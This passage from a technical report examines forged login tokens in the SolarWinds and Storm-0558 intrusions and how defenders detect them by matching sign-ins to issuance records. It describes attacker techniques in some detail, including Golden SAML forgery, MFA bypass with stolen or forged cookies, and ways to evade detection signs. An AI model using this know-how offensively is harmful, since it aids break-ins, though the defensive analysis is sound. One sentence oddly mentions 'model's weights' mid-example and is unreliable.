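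Forgery was one technique among several. Microsoft told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the intruders had used Golden SAML to reach Office 365 accounts in only 15 per cent of the attacks it saw. ProPublica reports that Microsoft had identified 60 cases by then, so about nine involved Golden SAML. The company had a reason to prefer a low figure, and it could count only the cases it had noticed. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that there were certainly other victims.

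The percentage also gives every victim equal weight, but a technique that appears in nine cases can still account for some of the most serious losses. According to ProPublica, the intruders used the SAML weakness to take data from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the National Institutes of Health. They also used it to compromise dozens of Treasury Department email accounts, including those of the department's highest officials.

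The other approaches leave different evidence. CISA saw the intruders add their own credentials to application accounts that already had access to a customer's cloud. Reads made this way can appear under the application's name, with no employee involved. CISA believed that in at least one incident the intruder had made the victim's cloud trust a new identity provider, so that logins could take place entirely outside the victim's systems. CrowdStrike's *Early Bird Catches the Wormhole* describes victims that required multi-factor login for every Office 365 account. The intruders got past it with stolen cookies, small files that a browser keeps to show that a user has already logged in. A stolen cookie comes from a real login, so an investigator who searched only for missing logins would not find the theft.

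### A forged second factor

In a related case involving a smaller forgery, the security firm Volexity dealt with three break-ins by the same group at one US think tank, according to Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers’ capabilities include bypassing MFA*. The first time, the intruders had gone undetected for several years. After Volexity removed them, they returned through a flaw in the think tank's mail server. The third time, they entered through Orion.

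Near the end of the second incident, Volexity saw the group open a mailbox that should have required a second factor from Duo, an authentication provider. *How the SolarWinds Hackers Bypassed Duo's Multi-Factor Authentication* (Schneier, 2020) reproduces Volexity's account. The mail server recorded a correct username and password, then treated the second factor as complete and let the user in without asking for it. Duo's own log contained no attempt to log in to that account.

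Volexity determined that the intruder had taken a secret key for Duo from the mail server, which explained this mismatch. It ruled out other causes, such as the intruder taking over a session that the real user had approved earlier. In a copy of the server's memory, it found that the intruder had presented a cookie linked to a Duo session. With the key, the intruder could compute a cookie value that the server would accept as proof of the second factor. The intruder still needed the user's name and password, so this key gave them less than a SAML signing key would have.

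Volexity said this was not a vulnerability in Duo, and Schneier agreed. SecurityWeek reports that the attack was possible because the victim had not changed all such secrets after discovering the earlier breach. Several commenters on Schneier's post disagreed, arguing that a server that only needs to check a second factor shouldn't hold a secret that can fabricate one. This is the drawback of a shared key described earlier, and a public key on the mail server would have avoided it.

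The readers' criticism of the design is sound, but a better design might not have protected the mailbox. Schneier quotes the technology site Ars Technica, which argued that the intruders had enough control over the mail server to defeat almost any defence. They might, for example, have altered the check. A public key would at least have denied them a way to keep forging after they lost control of the server.

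### How FireEye found its intruder

The campaign came to light through a log entry about a phone. In late November 2020, Mandia told Congress, FireEye's staff investigated an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. His prepared statement says only that the company "ascertained" that the employee had not registered the device, but Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* and ASIS International both confirm that FireEye asked the employee whether he had registered a new phone, and he said no.

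The alert was first rated "severity zero". Mandia told Dark Reading that the intruder was "accessing our network just like our employees do". Comparing the identity provider's records with those of other services would probably not have exposed the intruder, who was using the real login system with a phone it accepted. The system would therefore have recorded genuine logins. The entry correctly showed that someone had registered a phone on the account, but FireEye learned only by asking the employee that he had not registered it.

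FireEye announced on 8 December that an intruder had broken in and taken tools the company used to test customers' security. It still didn't know how the intruder had got in. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation. After exhausting almost every other lead, investigators examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers and took the Orion software apart. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes a Mandiant executive as saying that investigators went through 50,000 lines of code to find the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

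FireEye then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature in the malicious code that stopped it from running. Mandia cautioned that this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. Stopping the code also could not cancel a signing key that they had already copied.

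## Storm-0558: tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 Storm-0558, which Microsoft renamed Antique Typhoon the next year, forged tokens with a single signing key that belonged to Microsoft. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group could use the key to enter almost any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The SolarWinds intruders had needed a separate key for each organisation whose tokens they forged.

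A SolarWinds victim with its own identity provider could investigate by comparing that provider's log with the cloud provider's. In 2023, Microsoft ran both the identity provider and the mail service, so its customers depended on it for both logs.

The intrusion was possible because Microsoft's services still accepted an old key for consumer accounts, and a faulty check let tokens signed with that key open business mailboxes.

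### An old key that still worked

Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com mailboxes. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this when it had trouble securing its consumer key systems. SC Media's *Microsoft key stolen by Chinese hackers provided access far beyond Outlook* reports that the key's public certificate expired on 4 April 2021. Services kept accepting the key's signatures for two more years.

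Companies replace signing keys regularly, a practice called rotation, so that a stolen key eventually stops working. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft rotated the keys for its consumer login system, which was more than 20 years old, rarely and by hand. Microsoft stopped rotating these keys altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had automated rotation for business customers and planned to do so for consumers, but still hadn't by 2023. It also had no automatic alerts to warn staff about the age of active keys.

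Microsoft calls the key "inactive", while *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* (Schneier, 2023) calls it expired and counts its acceptance as one of two serious failures. A key is fully retired only when the identity provider has stopped signing with it and services have stopped accepting its signatures. By 2023 Microsoft was no longer supposed to be signing new tokens with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it, which was all that a thief holding the key needed.

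### A consumer key that opened business mailboxes

Microsoft manages consumer and business keys in separate systems, and each kind should work only for its own kind of account. The old key was a consumer key, so without a second failure, Storm-0558 could have used it to read officials' personal mail but not the mailboxes of the State and Commerce Departments.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces this failure to September 2018. Customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, so Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both at a single web address. A service that used this address had to check two things:

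1. Does the signature fit one of the published keys?
2. May that key sign for this kind of account?

Microsoft explained the second check in its documentation, but the code library it gave developers for verifying tokens performed only the first. When the mail service's developers switched to the shared address in 2022, they wrongly assumed that the library did both and didn't add the missing check. As a result, the mail service checked that a token's signature was genuine but not whether the signing key was valid for that system.

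Microsoft explains that the group used the forged token to log in to Outlook on the web, then obtained an access token from the mail service's own interface. A design flaw let the group exchange that token for a new one and keep renewing its access with tokens that Microsoft's own system had produced. The logs available to customers did not show how these tokens were related, so a customer who noticed a strange mailbox read couldn't trace it back to the login with the forged token.

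Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that a consumer key could be used to access business email. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group might have found out by trial and error.

### Whose mail the group read

Microsoft (2023) said in its first public statement, on 11 July 2023, that the intrusion had affected about 25 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board later counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, with at least 391 of the accounts in the United States. The organisations included four foreign government bodies, three think tanks and four educational institutions.

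The individual victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and possibly longer, because Microsoft based its starting date of 15 May on logs that covered only about a month.

These numbers are small for a group that could have entered almost any mailbox in the service. Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The choice of targets supports this, since several of the compromised State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing in June.

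### The State Department's rule

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security staff noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems. The next day, a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts.

The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, the log where Exchange Online records the opening of mailbox items. State's staff had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. They had listed every application that opened mailboxes in the department's systems and established how each normally behaved. The rule compared new log entries with this baseline and raised an alert when an application departed from it.

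According to CISA and the FBI's advisory *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), which does not name the department, the entries stood out because they contained the identifier of an application that did not normally open mailboxes there. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log or event that would have revealed the activity.

A similar entry for Okafor might show her account name, her own mailbox and an ordinary working hour. A rule that checked whether her account was allowed to read her mail would not have flagged it. State's rule instead compared the program that opened the mailbox with the programs that usually opened it, so it could catch an intruder whose forged tokens contained the right names.

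But the rule could not identify forged tokens. A stolen token used through the same unusual application would also have triggered it, and a forged token used through an ordinary mail program might not have. The alert gave State a reason to investigate but did not show how the intruder had got in.

State also had to decide whether the alert indicated a real intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that the activity "could have been considered normal", and the rule had raised false alarms before. State's staff rated the event as moderate but reported it to Microsoft the same day, a Friday. They worked through a holiday weekend and by 19 June had confirmed that an intruder had entered six accounts. The account holders' connection with the Beijing trip gave the staff a pattern to follow.

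Few other organisations could have done this. The log came with a premium licence that few, if any, of the other victims had bought. Few organisations with the log examined it closely, because it contains so many entries. State had the licence and people who knew what normal use looked like.

### The search for stolen tokens

Microsoft's analysts quickly linked the activity to Storm-0558, but at first they wrongly assumed that the group was stealing tokens the identity provider had properly issued, probably with malware on customers' devices. The assumption was reasonable because Microsoft had seen the group show interest in token theft since at least August 2021, but had not seen it forge tokens with a signing key. In August 2021 the group was also inside Microsoft's corporate network, using an engineer's replayed token.

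Because of this guess, investigators turned to the victims' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting them. The Commerce Department, which learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, also collected affected users' devices and suspended the use of their mailboxes. The devices could not reveal how the group was making its tokens.

The first message Congressman Bacon noticed from Microsoft asked him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly, but a new password would not have kept out an intruder who could forge tokens. About a month later the FBI told him that an intruder had been in his email, that his devices were secure and that he had done nothing wrong.

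### Mail records without a matching token

Microsoft first determined that the group was getting in with "authentication artifacts" inside Exchange Online, internal credentials that the mail service normally derives from a token issued by Microsoft's identity provider, Azure AD (now Entra ID). Each artifact should therefore correspond to an issued token. Over several days, the analysts compared the group's artifacts with Microsoft's logs of Azure AD tokens and found no match.

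The missing issuance record was strong evidence against token theft, since Azure AD would have recorded issuing a stolen token. It did not prove forgery by itself, because a log can lose entries and a fault in the mail service might have produced the same artefacts. But forgery explained why the tokens worked even though Azure AD had no record of issuing them.

The analysts then suspected that the group had stolen a key for business accounts, since those were the accounts it was entering. They later found that the signatures came from the 2016 consumer key. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates this discovery to 26 June, ten days after State's report. Microsoft investigated through the night and gave the incident its highest urgency rating the next day.

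The same comparison can expose Golden SAML. Microsoft had both sets of records in 2023 but still took days to find the mismatch, partly because it was looking for stolen tokens rather than forged ones. It began looking only after a customer reported a problem.

### How the wrong key marked the intruder

Once Microsoft knew which key the group was using, it could find the rest of the activity much more easily. If a consumer key had signed a token for a business account, the token could not be genuine, because, as Microsoft put it, "no Microsoft system signs tokens in this way". Its staff could search the whole service for that combination without having to judge whether each login came from a likely place or at a likely hour.

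A consumer key was the right kind of key for the personal accounts, so there was no mismatch to reveal the group. But the Cyber Safety Review Board explains that Microsoft's identity system signed no tokens with the key once Microsoft had revoked it, so every use pointed to the intruder. The group kept trying to make tokens with the key after it stopped working, and these failed attempts also helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had gone.

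Microsoft believes it identified the exact number of people the group targeted. The marker makes this plausible for the period Microsoft's logs covered, but the marker could not recover records the company had already deleted. The search also took time, and Microsoft found more British victims after first telling Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about three affected accounts.

The marker was useful only to someone whose records included the signature or the key. Okafor's access record has no field for either. Shir Tamari of the cloud security company Wiz, quoted by SC Media, said that in most cases application owners do not have logs with the raw token or its signing key. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

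This also limits what anyone can say about the intrusion's reach. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* argued that the incident seemed broader than people had first assumed, because many other applications could have accepted tokens signed with the key, including Microsoft's own and those of other companies that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Microsoft had already reported seeing the forged tokens only in its two web mail services. The claims are compatible because Wiz was describing where the group could have used the key, and Microsoft was describing where it had seen the group use it.

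Microsoft's finding is good evidence about its own services, which it could search by key, but weaker evidence about an outside company's application. If that application accepted a forged token and logged only the account name, its owner could not have searched the logs for the stolen key.

### If the key had been current and correct

If the group had instead stolen a business key that Microsoft was using every day, genuine and forged tokens would have had signatures from the same key. The table compares the evidence from 2023 with what investigators could probably have expected in that case.

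| Evidence | With the 2016 consumer key | With a business key in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about an unusual application | Led State to the intrusion | Still available, since the rule did not examine the key |
| Mail records without a matching issued token | Led Microsoft to suspect forgery | Still available, if the issuance records were complete |
| Signing key | Separated the group's tokens from genuine ones | No help, since genuine tokens would use the same key |
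| Addresses of the intruder's servers | Linked the activity to Storm-0558 | Still available for the servers that Microsoft knew about |
| Attempts to use the key after its replacement | Helped to show the extent of the intrusion | Would mark later attempts but not earlier reads |

The State Department would still have raised the alarm, and Microsoft could still have concluded that someone was forging tokens. Finding the other 21 organisations would have been difficult. Microsoft would have had to match mail access against issuance records for all its customers, then work out which unmatched entries came from an intruder and which from lost records or faults.

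It could also have searched for the group's servers. Microsoft did this in 2023, using technical features the group's proxy servers shared to identify more of them. But this method finds only servers that fit the profile. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had used more sophisticated hidden networks in the past. The company believed an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler infrastructure, which was easier to identify once someone started looking.

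Microsoft's investigators were lucky that the group's key was the wrong one for business accounts and that its servers were easier than usual to recognise. If the group had held a current business key and hidden its servers better, the investigators would have had to depend mainly on the issuance records and on customers' knowledge of their own normal activity.

### Mailbox records that victims did not have

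The group had to open the mail regardless of which key it used. CISA imitated the group's method, as described earlier, and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. That conclusion applies to the interface the group used, which CISA could test, and not to every possible way of reading a mailbox.

CISA imitated the intrusion in its own test account. When it contacted Microsoft to share its work, Microsoft confirmed that it had seen the test but had not contacted CISA because it wanted to be more certain of the cause. Microsoft could therefore observe even a test of the intrusion, while most of the real victims could not see what had happened in their own mailboxes.

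After the discovery, Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for victims without the premium licence, but this recorded only later activity. Microsoft gave the Commerce Department parts of its audit logs and a list of network addresses to search for. Some of what Microsoft knew came from internal monitoring that customers could not use. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the incomplete data hampered Commerce's own assessment, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

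These victims had to rely largely on Microsoft to tell them which messages the group had read. CIO Dive reports that US lawmakers criticised the company for charging extra for such logs and that it reversed the policy in July 2023.

### When Microsoft blocked the key

The two main accounts of the intrusion give different dates for the end of the key's use. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for the discovery that the group was using it. It cites an unnamed source and Microsoft's technical post of July 2023. But the post does not mention 24 June, and gives these dates instead:

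| Date in 2023 | Step, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The web mail service stopped renewing tokens in the way that the group had exploited |
| 27 June | The web mail service stopped accepting tokens signed with the stolen key |
| 29 June | Microsoft finished replacing the key and revoked all the consumer signing keys then valid |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocked the key for all affected consumer customers, so that tokens already made would no longer work |

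Microsoft's order of events is more plausible, because the company would have had no obvious reason to revoke the key before it knew that the group had it. Microsoft may have taken some earlier measure on 24 June that neither account describes. The Cyber Safety Review Board's list of repairs runs from 24 June to 3 July, so the Board may have used "invalidated" to mean the start of a longer process.

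The difference affects how to read the logs. Suppose a Commerce official's mailbox shows an unexplained read on 25 June. If the key stopped working on the 24th, a newly forged token can't be the cause, and the investigator should look for a stolen password or a compromised device. If the web mail service accepted the key until the 27th, forgery is still the most likely explanation. For a personal account, that uncertainty lasts until 3 July.

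According to both accounts, the blocking worked. Microsoft saw the group try to get back into mailboxes it had lost by phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access. The group would have had little reason to do this if it still had a working key.

### How the group got the key

Nobody outside the group is known to have found out how or when it stole the key. Schneier considered the theft the second serious failure. He argued that such a key should have stayed in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. Microsoft says it has since moved its consumer keys to the more secure store it uses for business keys.

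In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation that seemed to settle the matter. It began with a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. The account went as follows:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a dump.
2. The dump should have left out the key, but a timing fault allowed the key to remain in it.
3. Staff moved the dump from the isolated signing network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and Microsoft's scans for secrets missed the key.
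4. Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's account that had access to this environment.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. It called this route "the most probable mechanism" and announced that its technical investigation was complete.

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected its explanation, saying it had never found a crash dump that contained the key. The timing fault had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. The original post had presented moving dumps out as standard practice, but the correction said it had been possible because no rule then prohibited it. Microsoft did not dispute that the group had compromised the engineer's account, but after the correction there was no evidence that the key had ever been anywhere that account could reach.

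Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that an operational error took the key out of the secure environment and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board is more sceptical. It reports that Microsoft had come to regard the crash dump theory as no more probable than its other theories, of which it was investigating 46, and had found no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly.

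Microsoft also has no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion with the 2023 one. It links them because it knows of no other time that Storm-0558 entered its network. This is a reason to investigate the 2021 intrusion first, but Storm-0558 is good at avoiding detection, so Microsoft may have missed other intrusions.

Microsoft took six months to correct its September post. It realised soon after publication that parts of the post were wrong and admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. Microsoft called the errors "not material", which the Board disputed, and published the correction only after repeated questions. Customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not properly judge the risk of staying with the service, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't be sure it has closed the route the thief used.

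The mistake also affected how far back customers thought they should search. In response to the September explanation, Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* advised organisations to check their logs from April 2021, the date of the supposed crash, to June 2023. Without a crash dump containing the key, the intruder could have stolen it at any time after Microsoft created it in 2016.

The group could not have used that flaw to read business mailboxes before 2022, when the mail service introduced the checking error as it switched to the shared key address. This limit does not apply to personal mailboxes, because the consumer key was meant to open them. Even if logs had survived from the years when Microsoft was still signing with the key, the signature would not distinguish a forged consumer token from a genuine one.

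When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, it was also still unknown whether the group had taken other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft had seen no sign of the group using another key, and revoking the old consumer keys would have made any stolen copies of them useless. As of June 2026, Microsoft had not updated its page about the theft since the correction of March 2024, and no later public finding appears to explain how the group got the key.

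## Detecting a token that was never issued

Three signs exposed Storm-0558: an unexpected application, mail access that matched no issued token, and signatures from the wrong kind of key. Defenders elsewhere can likewise look for a missing issuance record, a token whose contents differ from what the issuer normally produces, and unusual behaviour for the named account.

### Three signs and how an intruder can avoid them

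A forged token has no issuance record because the identity provider never made it. The mismatch Volexity found between the think tank's mail server and Duo's log was of this type. To avoid such a mismatch, an intruder usually needs control of the identity provider, to have it sign the token as MagicWeb did, or of the log, to add a matching entry. But if the defender matches records only by user and time, an intruder without either can forge a token for Okafor just after she logs in, and her own issuance record will seem to account for it.

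A token's contents can also give it away. An identity provider tends to fill in a token's lifetime, issue time and claims (its statements about the user and the login) in the same way each time. Weinert (2020), in *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs*, described how tokens from the SolarWinds campaign had broken these habits. (Solorigate was Microsoft's name for the campaign, and Weinert worked there.) Microsoft had seen tokens that:

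- lasted exactly 3,600 or 144,000 seconds, with no fraction of a second;
- arrived at the very moment of their stated issue, or before it;
- contained claims that the customer's identity provider had never sent before;
- claimed a second login factor for a login inside the company network, where the company didn't require one.

Weinert calls a token lifetime of 144,000 seconds (40 hours) exceptionally long. A lifetime of 3,600 seconds (one hour) is the default for a SAML token, so only the exactness of that lifetime was unusual. A defender who searched for tokens lasting more than an hour would have found the 40-hour tokens but missed the one-hour tokens.

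An intruder can avoid most of these mistakes by copying the lifetime, format and claims of a genuine token from the same identity provider. Weinert writes that Microsoft did not find the pattern in all cases. Signing with the wrong key is harder to avoid, because an intruder who knows which key is right must still obtain it. Storm-0558 could have avoided the wrong-key marker only by obtaining a business key.

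Other forgers are careless. Kerberos tickets normally last ten hours, but *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*, guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States and three allied countries, notes that one popular forging program gives them a lifetime of ten years.

To avoid the kind of unusual behaviour that State's mailbox rule caught, the intruder has to know the user's habits and control a machine in a plausible place. The agencies warn in their guidance that an intruder can use forged SAML tokens to mimic a user's normal login times and activity. Someone who has read a few weeks of Okafor's mail would know roughly when she starts work and when she is on holiday.

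### Sygnia's matching method

After the SolarWinds campaign, the security company Sygnia described how to search for missing issuance records in networks that use AD FS, Microsoft's on-premises identity provider. Sygnia's *Detection And Hunting Of Golden SAML Attack* lists the log entries that a genuine login leaves on the AD FS server, and one that it leaves on the domain controller, which checks passwords and issues Kerberos tickets in a Windows network. Windows numbers each type of entry.

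| Log | Entry | Genuine login | Forged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD FS server | 1202: AD FS validated a new credential | Present | Absent |
| Domain controller | 4769: the AD FS server requested a Kerberos service ticket | Present | Absent, unless the intruder adds one |
| AD FS server | 1200: AD FS issued a valid token | Present | Absent |
| Cloud service | A successful login | Present | Present |

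A forged login bypasses AD FS, so nothing prompts the AD FS server to request a Kerberos ticket. According to Sygnia, an intruder could create a 4769 event by requesting a ticket, but could not produce the other two events, which require authenticating to AD FS. The defender therefore lists every SAML login to a cloud service and looks for those without the three matching events.

Requiring all three may flag some legitimate logins. Microsoft defines event 1202 as the successful validation of fresh credentials. When Okafor opens a second service without typing her password again, AD FS would log a new 1200 for her but perhaps no new 1202.

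The agencies' guidance applies the same reasoning to golden tickets. The domain controller records a request for a user's first ticket as event 4768 and a request for a service ticket as event 4769. A golden ticket is a forged first ticket, so using one to request a service ticket leaves a 4769 with no corresponding 4768.

Sygnia warns that its method misses an intruder who adds a trusted server of their own instead of stealing the key. AD FS records this change in events 307 and 510, which a defender can check for an unfamiliar name. Intruders can make the change at the cloud service instead, so the defender has to check there too. Weinert reports that the SolarWinds intruders gave their false identity providers names very close to the real ones, and gives the example of a genuine server called FED_SERVER01 and a false one with the letter O in place of the zero.

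A forged token can also go unnoticed when an organisation chains its identity providers. For example, AD FS might issue a token to Entra ID, which then issues its own token to an application. If an intruder forges the first token, Entra ID still issues the second one properly, so the application's records match Entra ID's. Sygnia therefore advises defenders to match each issuer's records with those of each system that accepts its tokens.

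This matching happens only after the service has let the intruder in. A service that checks every token against a database of issued tokens can reject the forgery before granting access. The next section covers that design.

### LogRhythm's laboratory reconstruction

LogRhythm, which sells log-analysis software, tested Sygnia's method by forging a token for a test user and logging in to Office 365 with it. Staff collected the Windows security logs, including the AD FS events, and Office 365's login records. LogRhythm's *Analysis and Detection of Golden SAML Attacks* concludes that event 1200, which records that a token was issued, is enough for a detection rule, though the other two events are useful to an investigator.

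Organisations had to turn on logging before they could match sign-ins against records of issued tokens. AD FS needed a change to the Windows audit policy and another in its own settings, and an administrator had to turn on user activity recording in Office 365. An organisation that makes these changes only after it suspects a forgery can't recover the missing records.

The staff then compared the logs and found that logins did not match issued tokens one to one. For one user, the timeline showed many logins to Office 365 but only one issued token. The service had kept the user's first session open, so the later logins needed no new token. LogRhythm found from Microsoft's documentation that a session can last more than 90 days, which made it impractical to search for the original token by time alone.

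A field in the sign-in log provided a better test. It held one value when a login required a SAML token and another when the existing session was enough. LogRhythm's rule checks only the logins that required a token and raises an alert if AD FS has no event 1200 for the same user. The field did not distinguish the two kinds of login during the 14 days new users had to finish setting up their accounts.

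The rule also has to match each user across both logs. Office 365 identified people as okafor@example.com, while Windows used EXAMPLE\okafor, so a program that compares the two as plain text will find no matches. LogRhythm linked them with a feature of its own product. Other organisations would have to maintain their own list of matching names. Differences between the clocks are another difficulty, as the security blog trackr.live points out. If the cloud service's clock is two minutes slow, a genuine login can appear to come before the token that allowed it.

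The reconstruction shows that defenders can narrow the search to logins that should have an issuance record, but not how well the rule would work in a large organisation. The company knew which login it had forged, and it doesn't report how many forgeries the rule would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

### MITRE's detection strategy

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (DET0148, 21 October 2025) combines all three signs in five searches, which MITRE calls analytics. The first uses Sygnia's event numbers and also looks for tokens with an abnormal lifetime, issuer or set of claims.

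Two more analytics use the same matching method. In Amazon's cloud, the defender looks for SAML logins with no corresponding record at the identity provider. On Windows systems, they look for people who reached a cloud application with no earlier login or Kerberos activity.

The last two concern web applications and Office 365. They cover logins without a second factor, claims that don't fit the user's profile, and privileged mailboxes opened without an earlier interactive login. They also cover a single token used in different parts of the world, or by several programs, within a short time. That last search is better suited to stolen tokens than forged ones, since a forger can make a new token for every login.

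MITRE ATT&CK lets defenders set the thresholds, including the longest acceptable token lifetime, for which it gives one hour as an example, and how many times a token may reappear before it counts as suspicious. Stricter settings should catch more forgeries but also raise more false alarms, and MITRE gives no error rates to guide the choice.

### Two hundred false alarms a day

Suppose Okafor's company records 200,000 accesses a day, one of which uses a forged token, and tries to match each access to an issuance record. The forged access never has a match, but neither do 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones, because a record is missing or the clocks or user names do not line up. The company therefore finds about 200 unmatched genuine accesses a day alongside the forged one. These figures are invented, but they show how the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the records.

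| Genuine accesses without a match | False alarms a day | Chance that a given alert is the forgery | Staff time at 15 minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 200 | 1 in 201 (0.5%) | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | About 20 | 1 in 21 (5%) | 5 hours |
| 0.001% | About 2 | 1 in 3 (33%) | Under an hour |

The rule catches the forgery in every row. But in the first row, the company would need at least six people working full time to check all the alerts, and they would soon get used to finding nothing. Cutting the gap to 0.001 per cent makes it practical to investigate every alert.

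One forgery a day is also a generous assumption. If an intruder forges one token a year, the company gets about 73,000 false alarms per forgery at the first rate and 730 at the last.

The company can reduce the number of false alarms without improving its records. If the 200,000 accesses belong to 10,000 sessions, it only needs to match the login that began each session to an issuance record, as LogRhythm's rule does. At the same failure rate, that leaves about ten false alarms a day. The company could also allow a longer gap between an issuance record and an access, so that slow clocks cause fewer failures. But this gives the intruder more time around each genuine login to use a forged token undetected.

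Staff could also require a second sign, such as an unfamiliar network address, before investigating an unmatched access. If one in 50 of the unmatched genuine accesses comes from an unfamiliar address, this cuts the 200 alerts to four. But staff will miss an intruder who connects through a server in the user's usual city.

### What researchers have measured

A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no measured detection or false-alarm rate for forged login tokens. The nearest result is from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a broader comparison of detection methods on simulated logs from 35 sources. The logs contained 52 attack cases among about 620,000 events, along with innocent activity made to look suspicious.

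Fixed rules that match known signs of attack found 73 per cent of the cases but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, those rules found nothing. Neither did correlation, which links events from different records and is the method closest to Sygnia's. Comparing accounts with their normal behaviour found 7 per cent. The best method combined several signals, giving more weight to rare ones, and found 49 per cent.

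It is unclear whether the study included forged tokens, so these percentages can't be used as estimates for them. A forged token may be easier to find than the average simulated attack because it leaves a definite gap in a particular log. Still, the results support the invented example's point that a method can find most attacks and be of little use to a team with time to check only ten alerts a day.

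The log-analysis company Splunk withdrew its rule *AWS SAML Access by Provider User and Principal*, which searched Amazon's logs for SAML access, because the rule no longer effectively identified malicious activity. The withdrawal is weak evidence against matching, since the rule searched Amazon's logs, where genuine and forged logins can look alike.

### When a missing record points to forgery

A missing issuance record suggests forgery only if a genuine token would have left one, so the log has to be complete. Records can also go missing without any intruder. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs for more than two weeks in September 2024, including data from Entra. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* traces the loss to a bug in the software that uploaded the logs. A customer who matched logins against the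 surviving records could have found many logins with no issuance record, even if no token had been forged.

Even a log that is working normally can leave out genuine tokens. In *Full Disclosure* in March, nyxgeek (2026) described two flaws, since repaired, that let someone obtain valid Entra ID tokens with no entry in the sign-in log. The actor tokens that Mollema studied are a clearer case, because Entra ID kept no record of issuing any of them. If a defender had tried to match Exchange's requests to records of issued actor tokens, every legitimate request would have looked like a forgery.

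The records must also go back far enough. If an identity provider keeps them for only about 30 days, as Weinert writes Microsoft generally did, the issuance record for a session that began two months ago will be missing because of its age. Weinert encouraged customers who wanted a longer history to store the logs themselves. Microsoft also never logged complete tokens, so an investigator could not later examine the full contents of a suspicious one.

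Finally, the intruder must not be able to change the log. This is hard to guarantee with AD FS, because an intruder normally needs administrator access to the server to steal its key, and the issuance records are on the same server. Deleting them would leave genuine logins without a match too, so the forged one would no longer stand out. Adding a false 1200 entry would be worse, because the forged login would then seem to have a proper record.

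*Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises* recommends collecting the server's logs centrally. The copies protect the evidence only if the intruder can't alter them too. Windows records event 1102 when someone clears the security log, so an investigator who finds that event at least knows not to treat missing entries as evidence.

The chance that an access with no matching record was forged also depends on other evidence. Suppose again that 0.1 per cent of genuine accesses have no matching record and that every forged one lacks it. A missing record is then 1,000 times as likely if the token was forged. If only one access in 200,000 is forged, the chance that an unmatched access is forged is still only about 1 in 200. But suppose the investigators find an event 70, which shows that someone exported the private key from AD FS, and no administrator can explain it. They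 now estimate that one in 100 reads of the model's weights is forged. The chance that an unmatched read of those files is forged is then about 91 per cent.

Several missing records may have a single cause, so they are not necessarily stronger evidence than one. If 40 of Okafor's colleagues also have unmatched logins in the same ten minutes, a failed upload is probably the cause. If only hers are unmatched and they continue for days, the company has much more reason to suspect a forger. It should first check whether someone recently changed her user name in only one of the two systems, because then none of her logins would match.

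## Token systems that make forgery harder or visible

A service can check for a record that a token was issued before it grants access, and refuse the token if there is none. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended this to cloud companies in 2024, along with seven other mechanisms, and found that each was already in use by at least one major provider.

The eight mechanisms serve different purposes. A database check can stop a forged token, key rotation limits how long a stolen key works, and a hidden marker might only raise an alert.

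### Checking each token against a database

When Okafor logs in, the identity provider records her token in a database before sending it. The file store looks up each token it receives and refuses any that has no entry, even if the signature is valid. To use a forged token, an intruder with the signing key would also have to add an entry to the database.

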